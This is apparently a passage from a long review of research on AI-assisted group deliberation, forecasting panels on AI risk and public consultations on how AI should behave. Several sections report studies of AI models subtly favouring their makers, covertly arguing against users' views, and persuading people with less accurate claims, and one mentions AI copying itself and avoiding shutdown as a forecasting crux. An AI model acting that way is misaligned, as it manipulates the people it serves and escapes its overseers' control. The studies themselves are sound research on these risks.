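The AI facilitator got groups to mention about three more of the 30 facts than they did without help (d = 0.61). It addressed silent members by name much more often than the human facilitators did. But groups did not choose better. The differences in the last column could be due to chance, and the data are consistent with anything from a 23-point fall to a 7-point rise compared with no help.

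The groups' main difficulty was weighing the facts. If they had added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 63 per cent of those with the AI facilitator and 60 per cent of those without help would have picked the best city. Their choices depended more on what they heard about the runner-up, which every member had favoured at the start. This fits Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's finding that people judge new facts in light of their existing preferences.

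By contrast, the AI facilitator that Córdova and colleagues tested did help groups choose the right job candidate. It could summarise, encourage a quiet member or play devil's advocate, and it spoke only when a model rated one of these actions as likely to help. In a third of the 138 groups it wrote to the whole group, and in another third it sent each member private messages. Both versions led to the same number of correct decisions.

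Differences between the tasks could explain the conflicting results. In Córdova and colleagues' hiring task, each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group disagreed from the start. The instructions also defined the best candidate as the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, which made the facts easy to weigh. But their facilitator was also better designed and used a newer model, GPT-5, so the task may not fully explain the difference in results.

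The two teams also defined success differently. Alsobay and colleagues judged a group by its majority's choice, while Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous, so some of the improvement may have come from persuading a last dissenter when two members were already right. Consistent with this, groups whose members got private messages improved as much as the other facilitated groups, but did not share significantly more private facts than groups with no help.

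### A chatbot before the discussion

AI can also help before people meet. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities before they discussed a policy in groups of three. Some talked to a chatbot that asked about their views, knowledge and assumptions, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without help. The rest watched an unrelated video. The policies were work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition, and ending federal money for public broadcasting.

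The researchers graded the 391 discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues devised in 2003 for political debates. It draws on Habermas's view that people should justify their demands and take each other's arguments seriously. Li and colleagues adapted it for online chat:

| Dimension | Scale | What earns the top mark |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0–1 | Responding to what others said |
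| Level of justification | 0–3 | Giving at least two complete reasons |
| Content of justification | Categories | Appealing to the common good |
| Respect for groups | 0–2 | Saying something positive about the people affected |
| Respect for demands | 0–2 | Saying something positive about others' proposals |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0–3 | Acknowledging an opposing argument and seeing value in it |
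| Constructive politics | 0–2 | Proposing a compromise on the issue itself |

A language model scored every relevant message, and the group's score was the average of its messages' totals. A message that said only "I'm against it" would get 0 for justification, counterarguments and constructive politics.

Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored higher than those that had watched the video (d = 0.31) and those that had reflected in writing (d = 0.27). The difference from the video groups was 0.23 points, equivalent to about one message in four scoring a point higher. Writing alone had no detectable effect on the discussions. The improvement was larger in groups with members on both sides of the issue (d = 0.38) and close to zero in one-sided groups, but only 88 groups were one-sided.

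The choice of judge weakens this evidence. Li and colleagues used Google's Gemma 4 as both the chatbot and the judge. If people who had just talked to Gemma wrote a little more like it, the judge might have scored their messages higher for style. The researchers also had Gemini score all the messages, and the two models' scores for each group were closely correlated (0.88). But both models come from Google and may favor similar writing.

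They also had three people score each of 108 of the messages. The human and Gemma total scores agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.70), but their scores for respect for groups had almost no relationship (0.05), partly because most messages got the same mark. With only 36 messages from each condition, the check was too small to show whether Gemma favoured the people who had used the chatbot. Having human raters score whole discussions without knowing which activity came first would settle this.

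During the seven minutes, 30 per cent of chatbot users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23 per cent of those who wrote and 17 per cent of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, ratings in all three groups had moved by about the same amount, so the chatbot had apparently brought forward some of the reconsideration that the discussion would have caused anyway. This is reassuring for anyone worried about manipulation, though the groups may not have changed their ratings for equally good reasons.

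Participants who reflected in writing ended that stage with slightly more extreme positions than those who watched the video (d = 0.14). Mercier and Sperber's theory of reasoning would predict this for people thinking alone.

### Sending an AI to deliberate for you

Even a short discussion takes more time than many people will give to a public question. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) presents a public website where AI agents deliberate on their users' behalf. An agent interviews its user and stores what it learns. It can then join deliberations by itself, write the opinion it predicts its user would hold, propose group statements and rank those of other agents. The site uses the Schulze method to pick a winning statement from the rankings, and recalculates the result whenever someone joins or changes something. Users can edit anything their agent has written.

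By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 140 deliberations. Low and colleagues used software to compare the wording and meaning of opinions within each deliberation. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike (0.745, where 1 means identical) than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". This suggests that the opinions came partly from the language model. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may have more distinctive opinions to begin with.

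Users rarely corrected their agents. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. A right to correct mistakes offers little protection if users don't notice them, and the more often an agent takes part, the more users have to check.

Results from the site also support the worry about bland statements. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement, with two language models as judges. The site's own method came closest to what the agents' users were supposed to believe, but the judges gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but its statements generally represented the agents less well. More precise statements about who should do what give more people a reason to object. None of these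 tests measured whether the users themselves felt represented.

### Minority views and public acceptance

An AI that summarises a discussion could quietly drop minority views. Tessler and colleagues used software to check for this, placing each opinion and group statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree". In the first statements, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29, which matched minorities' average share of group members (29 per cent). After the round of criticism, the weight rose to 0.36. On a scale from 0 to 100, if the majority's average position is 80 and the minority's is 20, this moves the statement from about 63 to 58.

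So minorities influenced the machine's statements, and letting them criticise a draft increased that influence. But a statement's position between "agree" and "disagree" doesn't show whether it included the minority's reasons. Someone might oppose facial recognition because it misidentifies black people more often, and a statement could move towards "disagree" while mentioning only cost. A minority in a group of five is also at least a fifth of the group, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen to a view held by 20 people in 1,000, which would be much easier to leave out of a summary. As one remedy, Sara Fish and colleagues have proposed publishing several statements, chosen so that every sizeable group has one that represents it.

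People who have used these systems mostly accept them, but these users are self-selected. Nearly all were paid volunteers from online research sites, and someone who dislikes the idea of AI in politics can choose not to sign up. When Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch asked people in Germany about a hypothetical deliberation, respondents were less willing to take part if AI would run it, and they expected lower quality. If such people stayed away from a real event, the remaining participants would no longer represent the public, however well the AI treated them.

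A facilitator's design also seems to affect how well people accept it. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, people rated the facilitator that wrote to the whole group higher than the one that sent private messages, although groups did equally well with both. Some disliked not knowing what the facilitator had told the others in private.

### Four ways to count success

The main experiments measured success so differently that an AI could do well in one and fail in another:

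| Study | Agreement | Quality of discussion | Participants' ratings | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | Up about 8 points | No discussion | Preferred the AI's statements | Not measured |
| Parisi and colleagues | No significant change | Participation no more equal | Preferred a facilitator | Not measured |
| Li and colleagues | Not the main aim | Higher index score | Few lasting differences in attitudes | Not measured |
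| Alsobay and colleagues | Not the main aim | More facts shared | No difference | No significant change |
| Córdova and colleagues | More unanimous votes | More private facts, with the shared facilitator | No difference | Up from 33 to 57 per cent |

Agreement is a poor sign that a group has made the correct decision. About 90 per cent of the groups choosing a host city were unanimous, but only about a quarter chose the best one. Participants' ratings of their discussions are no more reliable. In the hiring experiment, people gave similar ratings with and without a facilitator, although groups with one were right much more often. The Discourse Quality Index does examine what people said, but a polite, well-argued message can score just as high when it rests on a false claim.

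Researchers understandably seldom measure how good a group's decisions are, because nobody can look up the right answer to a question such as how much immigration to allow. But they could include a few factual questions or forecasts relevant to the policy and check whether the group's answers became more accurate.

The two experiments with correct answers also lacked an obvious comparison, a shared document where members could paste their facts and count them. The host-city experiment blocked copying and pasting so that people had to choose what to share. Groups in real meetings can make a shared list, so a facilitator that beats unaided chat might not beat that list.

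## Panels and public deliberations about AI

Some panels have used these tools to try to forecast how dangerous AI will become, and companies and governments have used them to ask members of the public how it should behave.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimate the chances of global catastrophe from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other causes. Ezra Karger, one of the study's designers, described the procedure in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. The organisers then merged superforecaster teams with expert teams for another round of debate and revision. Finally,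 each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

Organisers usually reward forecasters for accuracy, but they can't do so in time when the questions are about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued that ordinary tournaments suit such questions badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. This tournament instead gave cash prizes to the participants whose explanations their teammates voted most useful. It also rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. Someone who thinks that a disaster has a 10 per cent chance but expects the others' median forecast to be 1 per cent gives both numbers, and earns more the closer the second is to the actual median. This encourages people to understand opposing views, but it can't reveal an error that the whole group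 shares.

The two groups gave these median forecasts for events by 2100:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38 per cent | 3 per cent |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | About 0.004 per cent | About 0.004 per cent |

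The last row shows that the experts were not more pessimistic about everything. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the same pattern elsewhere in the results. The groups agreed where there was clear past data, as with global warming, and disagreed about things that had never happened.

Months of argument changed the forecasts little. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI fell from 6 to 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 per cent. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with 12 times at the start. Karger suspected that news during the tournament might explain some of the movement. Dropout might also explain some of it. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* put the dropout rate at 51 per cent for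 experts and 19 per cent for superforecasters. For example, if five experts say 1, 3, 6, 10 and 20 per cent and the two most worried leave, the median falls from 6 to 3 per cent even though nobody has changed their mind.

Several participants blamed the format. In comments on the same announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting his own reasoning in the meantime, and another had wanted to set up calls to discuss disagreements in depth. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggested instead that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

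These estimates may be less reliable than they look. The researchers also asked several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI was 2 per cent. They then showed these people the known probabilities of some rare events and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. When the researchers later removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only "very unlikely". Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but the researchers had not tested this.

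### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. Four of them concerned AI's performance on difficult tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
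|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 per cent | 21.4 per cent |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 per cent | 25 per cent |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 per cent | 43.5 per cent |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 per cent | 8.6 per cent |
| Average | 9.7 per cent | 24.6 per cent |

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did worse. However, the same general progress in language models drove all four results, so they are closer to one independent observation than to four.

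The experts' lead may also be partly due to optimism about technology in general. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were more so. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Experts did worse than skilled forecasters in two other contests on AI, which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters predicted too little progress and the AI experts predicted even less.

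Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical superforecaster or expert did worse than two formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median probably did slightly better than the no-change formula, but not better than the trend formula. Many of the questions involved slow-moving figures or unlikely events, which favours such formulas.

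The participants with the most accurate short-term forecasts were about as worried about extinction as those with the least accurate, so the institute could not use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust, as it had hoped to do. This is only weak evidence that accuracy is irrelevant, because the more worried and less worried participants had mostly agreed about the near future. Karger pointed out that an exponential curve and a flat line look much the same at the start, so early results can't easily separate people who expect one from those who expect the other.

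### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again under better conditions. It recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who thought it fairly likely. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and talked on video calls, with help from moderators. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff suggested some of the experts.

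The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates cited a development outside the project, that politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

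In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested four explanations for the gap. One was that the two sides had not understood each other. That seems unlikely, because each could summarise the other's arguments well, and the sceptics had put in a median of 80 hours, compared with 31 for the worried group. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey, the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least concerned. Ignorance may explain some people's lack of concern, but it doesn't fit the sceptics in the Institute's study, who knew the arguments well. People who are already worried are also more likely to study the subject, which may account for some of the survey's result.

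Another explanation was that the two sides expected different things in the near future. To test it, participants looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. A consistent forecaster's belief today equals the average of the beliefs they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. In one of the institute's examples, someone puts the risk at 25 per cent and gives an event a 20 per cent chance. They would lower their estimate to 6.2 per cent if the event happened and raise it to 29.7 per cent if it did not:

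0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

A good crux is a question whose answer is uncertain and would change people's estimates a lot. One of the best that participants found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1 per cent chance. If a body did reach that conclusion, they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent, still far below the other side's. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

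The remaining explanations had more support. One was that the two sides disagreed about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent in the worried group. They also gave similar chances of AI doing severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the worried group. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the world in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450.

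The other was a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The worried experts also put more trust in arguments with many logical steps. Neither side could settle such differences by sharing a fact with the other, so it is not surprising that exchanging reasons had so little effect.

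A gap of this size may matter less for policy than it seems. One sceptic wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying as to a 25 per cent chance. Karger has suggested that people whose estimates of the risk differ tenfold might still support the same rules, such as making AI companies liable for harm. A panel could test this by rating policies directly.

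### Asking the same panel repeatedly

The tournament's forecasts closed in 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel can track later changes in opinion because it surveys people in repeated waves. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who give forecasts and explain them in writing. The institute also surveys the public for comparison.

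The fifth wave, published in February 2026, included a question about when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Five months later, the institute reported that AI had probably matched the superforecasters' score. Although the question was about beating that score, not just matching it, even the 2028 forecast now looks late.

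The written explanations were as useful as the forecast dates. Many superforecasters who expected an early AI win thought it would mean little, because the human scores dated from 2024 and so many AI systems were competing that one might beat those scores by luck. Good Judgment complained that the institute had left these doubts out of its short summary. Whatever Good Judgment's commercial motives, the median alone would have misled readers about what the panel believed.

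### Meta's forum on chatbots

In October 2023, Meta held a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should treat their users, working with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, and Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals in video groups of about ten, using Stanford's automated moderator. Another 1,108 people answered the surveys given before and after the discussions but did not join them.

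*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a better control group than America in One Room had. The polling firm YouGov formed both the invited group and the control group from people who had said they were interested in attending. But only 39 per cent of those invited took part, whereas 74 per cent of the controls answered the last survey, so the people who took part may still have been unusually keen.

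Chang and colleagues compared changes in participants' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, with changes in the control group's. They did this for 36 ratings in each of four countries, which makes 144 comparisons. Thirty were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about seven. The weekend did change opinions, then, but on most proposals any effect was too small to detect. This table shows some of the clearest results, with asterisks for significant ones:

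| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots use past conversations without telling the user | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| They do so only if the user knows and can delete the history | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
| People use chatbots in their relationships without telling the other person | −0.73* | +0.45* | +0.27 | −0.27 |

The first two rows are persuasive because all four countries moved in the same direction. After discussing privacy, people cared more about consent and were more willing to share data if asked for it. On the third proposal, Brazilians and Germans moved in opposite directions, so that result would be of little help to a company looking for one worldwide rule.

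Chang and colleagues also credited the deliberations with two changes that may have had other causes. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 percentage points, and the share who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12. They gave no control-group figures for either change, and many people were trying chatbots for the first time in late 2023.

Support for AI also rose in an earlier deliberative poll that did have a control group. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* reports that participants considered the use of AI to decide where refugees should live, whom to place in a welfare-to-work programme and whom to release on parole. They became more supportive overall as they learned more about these uses. Knowledge may reassure people, but a briefing can also make a technology seem more normal by presenting it as a set of practical choices.

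Meta chose the four countries, and the agenda covered questions such as whether chatbots should seem human or tell offensive jokes, but not whether companies should build more powerful models, or how fast. An advisory committee checked that the briefing was fair, but a fair briefing doesn't make up for questions missing from the agenda. Chang and colleagues told technology companies in general that participants wanted privacy and openness about data, but Meta made no commitment to act on this.

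Meta later repeated the exercise. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* reports on a forum with 550 people in the United States and India about devices such as smart glasses. Repeated use shows that a sponsor values the process, though possibly as much for the publicity as for the advice.

### A state law, AI agents and a county government

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024. It covered software that helps make important decisions about people, for example in hiring, health care and housing. In October 2025, before the law had taken effect, Fishkin's Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on its proposals. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

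The Colorado sample, with 52 participants and 67 controls, was too small to measure anything but very large changes. If people's ratings typically shift up or down by about 3 points between surveys, which fits the pattern of significant results in Meta's forum, the true effect would have to be about 1.5 points for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. None of the 144 effects in Meta's forum was that large. The national sample could detect effects of about 0.8 points.

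The politicians were using a different process. The same month, Governor Jared Polis called together a working group that met behind closed doors, often with business and technology groups on one side, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. The group published its recommendations in March 2026, and they became the basis of a new act that replaced the 2024 law, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports. Unlike the deliberators, the negotiators could block a bill. Earlier attempts to amend the law had failed because the interested parties could not agree.

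The next Stanford event involved companies from the start. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for users instead of only answering questions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. Academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance.

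Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to those uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing. The announcement reports no comparison with a control group. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underlined the importance of the company's existing priorities, security and privacy. The forum's conclusions may be right, but their agreement with what the company already planned is poor evidence that the forum influenced it. More companies agreed to join a second forum in 2026.

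In 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State asked 40 randomly selected residents how the county government should use AI. They met over three weekends and together spent more than 1,000 hours on the task. *Assembling in the Age of AI*, from the think tank New America, reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations with strong consensus.

The assembly had no control group, but it needed one less than an opinion survey does, because its purpose was to produce usable advice. It should be judged by what the county does next. Having 35 recommendations makes that harder, because officials can carry out only the easy ones and still truthfully say they adopted most of what residents asked for.

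### Public input in a model's training

Collective Constitutional AI went further than any of these consultations, because the public's answers changed a model. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a set of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on each other's through Pol.is. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers turned statements with broad support into a public constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's existing constitution.

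Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and a similar model on its own. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine characteristics, such as age and disability, and did about as well in language and mathematics. Few consultations can be compared so directly with what would have happened without them. However, the two constitutions also differed in wording and emphasis, and the organisers decided how to merge and rephrase people's statements, so their editing could explain some of the difference in bias.

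Anthropic did not adopt the whole public constitution, but when it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. Its own staff wrote most of its much longer constitution of January 2026. In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in several countries to rank answers from its models. It then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which describes how the models should behave, and revised some passages of the spec. Both companies kept the final say over which public preferences to use.

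### What makes AI a difficult subject

AI can change faster than a panel can report. Meta's participants judged the chatbots of 2023, and Colorado's debated a law the state soon replaced. Repeating a short survey is therefore probably more useful than holding one very thorough event, at least for questions about what AI can do. Opinions about consent and privacy may last longer, because they depend less on the latest model.

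Expert panels on AI risk also lack most of what helped groups elsewhere. Their members get no scores to learn from, and the sceptics and the worried experts still disagreed after learning each other's arguments. Such a panel can show what its members disagree about, but whether they agree is weak evidence of how large the danger is.

Members of the public can judge how a chatbot should treat them without forecasting anything, so that question suits deliberation better than those that require forecasts. Their influence has depended on who asked them and what that body controlled. Anthropic could put a principle directly into a model, and Snohomish County can rewrite its own rules, but neither could decide how fast the whole industry should move. So far, the organisations with the most power over AI have mostly asked the public how it should behave.

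## Designing AI-assisted deliberation about AI

A legislature might want to ask the public a harder question than how chatbots should behave, such as whether companies may release a powerful model before outsiders have tested it. It would have to assemble a process from mechanisms that other organisers have tried, mostly on easier subjects:

| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Where the evidence clashes | What AI could do more cheaply | Measurement that would expose failure |
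|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private judgment before discussion | Theory of cascades; laboratory (Diehl and Stroebe); FDA votes before and after | Newham and Midjord found little herding; Li and colleagues found that writing alone made views slightly more extreme | Collect and sort hundreds of first answers | Error of the final answer against the average of the first answers |
| Exchange of reasons | Laboratory (Rowe and Wright); tournament teams (Tetlock and Gardner) | Reasons did not help Dalkey's students and barely moved panels on existential risk | Summarise reasons anonymously | Share of facts known to one member that reach everyone |
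| Scoring and weighting | Tournaments (Atanasov and colleagues) | Short-term accuracy did not show whose long-term forecasts to trust (Forecasting Research Institute) | Keep scores and update weights | Brier score against a plain average on new questions |
| Balanced information | Field experiments (Fishkin and colleagues) | Goodin and Niemeyer credit information; Farrar and colleagues credit what happens on site | Answer questions about the briefing; translate it | Gap in opinion between people who read rival briefings |
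| Random recruitment | Sampling theory; comparisons with control groups (Fishkin and colleagues) | Invitations are random but acceptance is not (Chang and colleagues) | Send reminders and arrange times | First-survey answers of those who came against those who refused |
| Facilitation | Laboratory (Dennis and Wixom; Córdova and colleagues) | Alsobay and colleagues got more facts shared but no better choices | Encourage silent members in every group at once | Correct answers on a test problem, with and without the facilitator |
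| Explicit argument structure | Classroom (Cullen and colleagues); laboratory (Korb and colleagues) | Introne's groups became more consistent but hardly more accurate | Draw the map from ordinary conversation | Mistakes that speakers find in the map |
| A decision-maker committed to respond | Case histories (Texas, Join, Anthropic's public constitution) | Other causes could explain the Texas result | Track each recommendation and the reply to it | Changes from a draft decision published beforehand |

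The IDEA protocol already combines the first two mechanisms, and the first answers it collects show whether the discussion helped.

AI most changes the work required for facilitation and argument mapping, which organisations often dropped when a skilled facilitator left or when speakers had to do extra work for someone else's benefit. But trials have had conflicting results on whether AI facilitators help groups choose better, so an organiser should use them in some groups and not in others, and compare the results. Organisers should start by asking the decision-maker to promise a reply to the group's recommendations, because a decision-maker is more likely to promise one before seeing them than after. The evidence that such a promise helps is weaker than the evidence for the other mechanisms.

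### Why AI strains these designs

If advisers check a briefing on AI in March, it may describe outdated models by September. An AI aid could search for news every week and flag claims for the advisers to recheck. Rechecking takes up the advisers' time, and updating the briefing means that early and late groups read different facts, which makes their answers harder to compare.

Some questions resolve too late for forecasters to be scored, or never resolve. Organisers can still score forecasts of nearer events, but they should report the full range of long-term forecasts and the reasons for them.

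Many of the people who know most about advanced models work for the companies that new rules would restrict, or own shares in them. A panel that excluded them would lose their knowledge. Anonymity in a Delphi panel makes these conflicts of interest harder to manage, because it hides panellists' employers as well as their names. Organisers could label each anonymous comment with the writer's interests, such as "works for a developer", but in a small panel a label might identify the writer.

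The company that makes the aid may be a party to the dispute. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some models play down their own makers' controversies, and that the pattern shows up only in statistical tests too large for any user to run casually. The bias isn't universal. In one test in *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a post that mentioned their own maker, a rival or no company, then estimated the chance that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035. Two OpenAI models did not favour OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly lower figure when the post mentioned Google. Organisers can run the same check by swapping company names in their own material and comparing the summaries. The check takes many runs and would miss a bias towards the industry as a whole.

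### When the aid persuades

An AI that explains an issue to people can also change their minds about it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about political issues. Models told to supply facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the change in their opinions remained. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

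*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a campaign video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition. The chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points and the video by 13.5. A chat takes longer than a video of 30 to 60 seconds, so this doesn't show that chatbots persuade more per minute. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least, so an organiser's choice of supplier could affect how much participants' opinions change.

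Opinion surveys may also miss effects on what people do. In the second experiment in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.

The people in these studies had agreed to discuss a topic with a model that was trying to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, whereas a single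 openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. The chatbot had few opportunities to argue, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics.

This is reassuring about everyday chatbots but not about deliberation aids, because everyone in a deliberation discusses the topic. Another experiment by Velez and colleagues is a closer match. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that described it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to take a person from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. An aid could have a similar slant without anyone intending it, just as AI facilitators unintentionally shifted donations between charities.

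One safeguard against slant is to have the chatbot answer only from a written briefing of facts that advisers from opposing sides have checked. People would get less help, because the briefing would often not cover their questions. The restriction also wouldn't remove all slant, because the chatbot's answers would still include some parts of the briefing and leave out others.

### Many models, few independent opinions

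Models make many of the same mistakes, so using several instead of one dilutes any single model's slant less than it would if their errors were independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro 2026), three older models from different companies forecast 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. By the formula for correlated judges, the three count as about 1.2 independent models. The correlation overstates how far the models share misconceptions, because two forecasters who sensibly give 70 per cent to an event that then doesn't happen also make the same error.

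Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. People also fall for the same tempting wrong answers, so some agreement is normal. More worryingly, more accurate models made more similar errors.

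When models share errors, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

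Adding a model that differs from the others helps more than adding a similar one. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, searched for the best combination of five forecasts from five models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate on its own, but it was the hardest to replace because its forecasts were least like the others. Leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The researchers chose and scored the combinations on the same 113 questions, so the benefit would probably be smaller on new ones.

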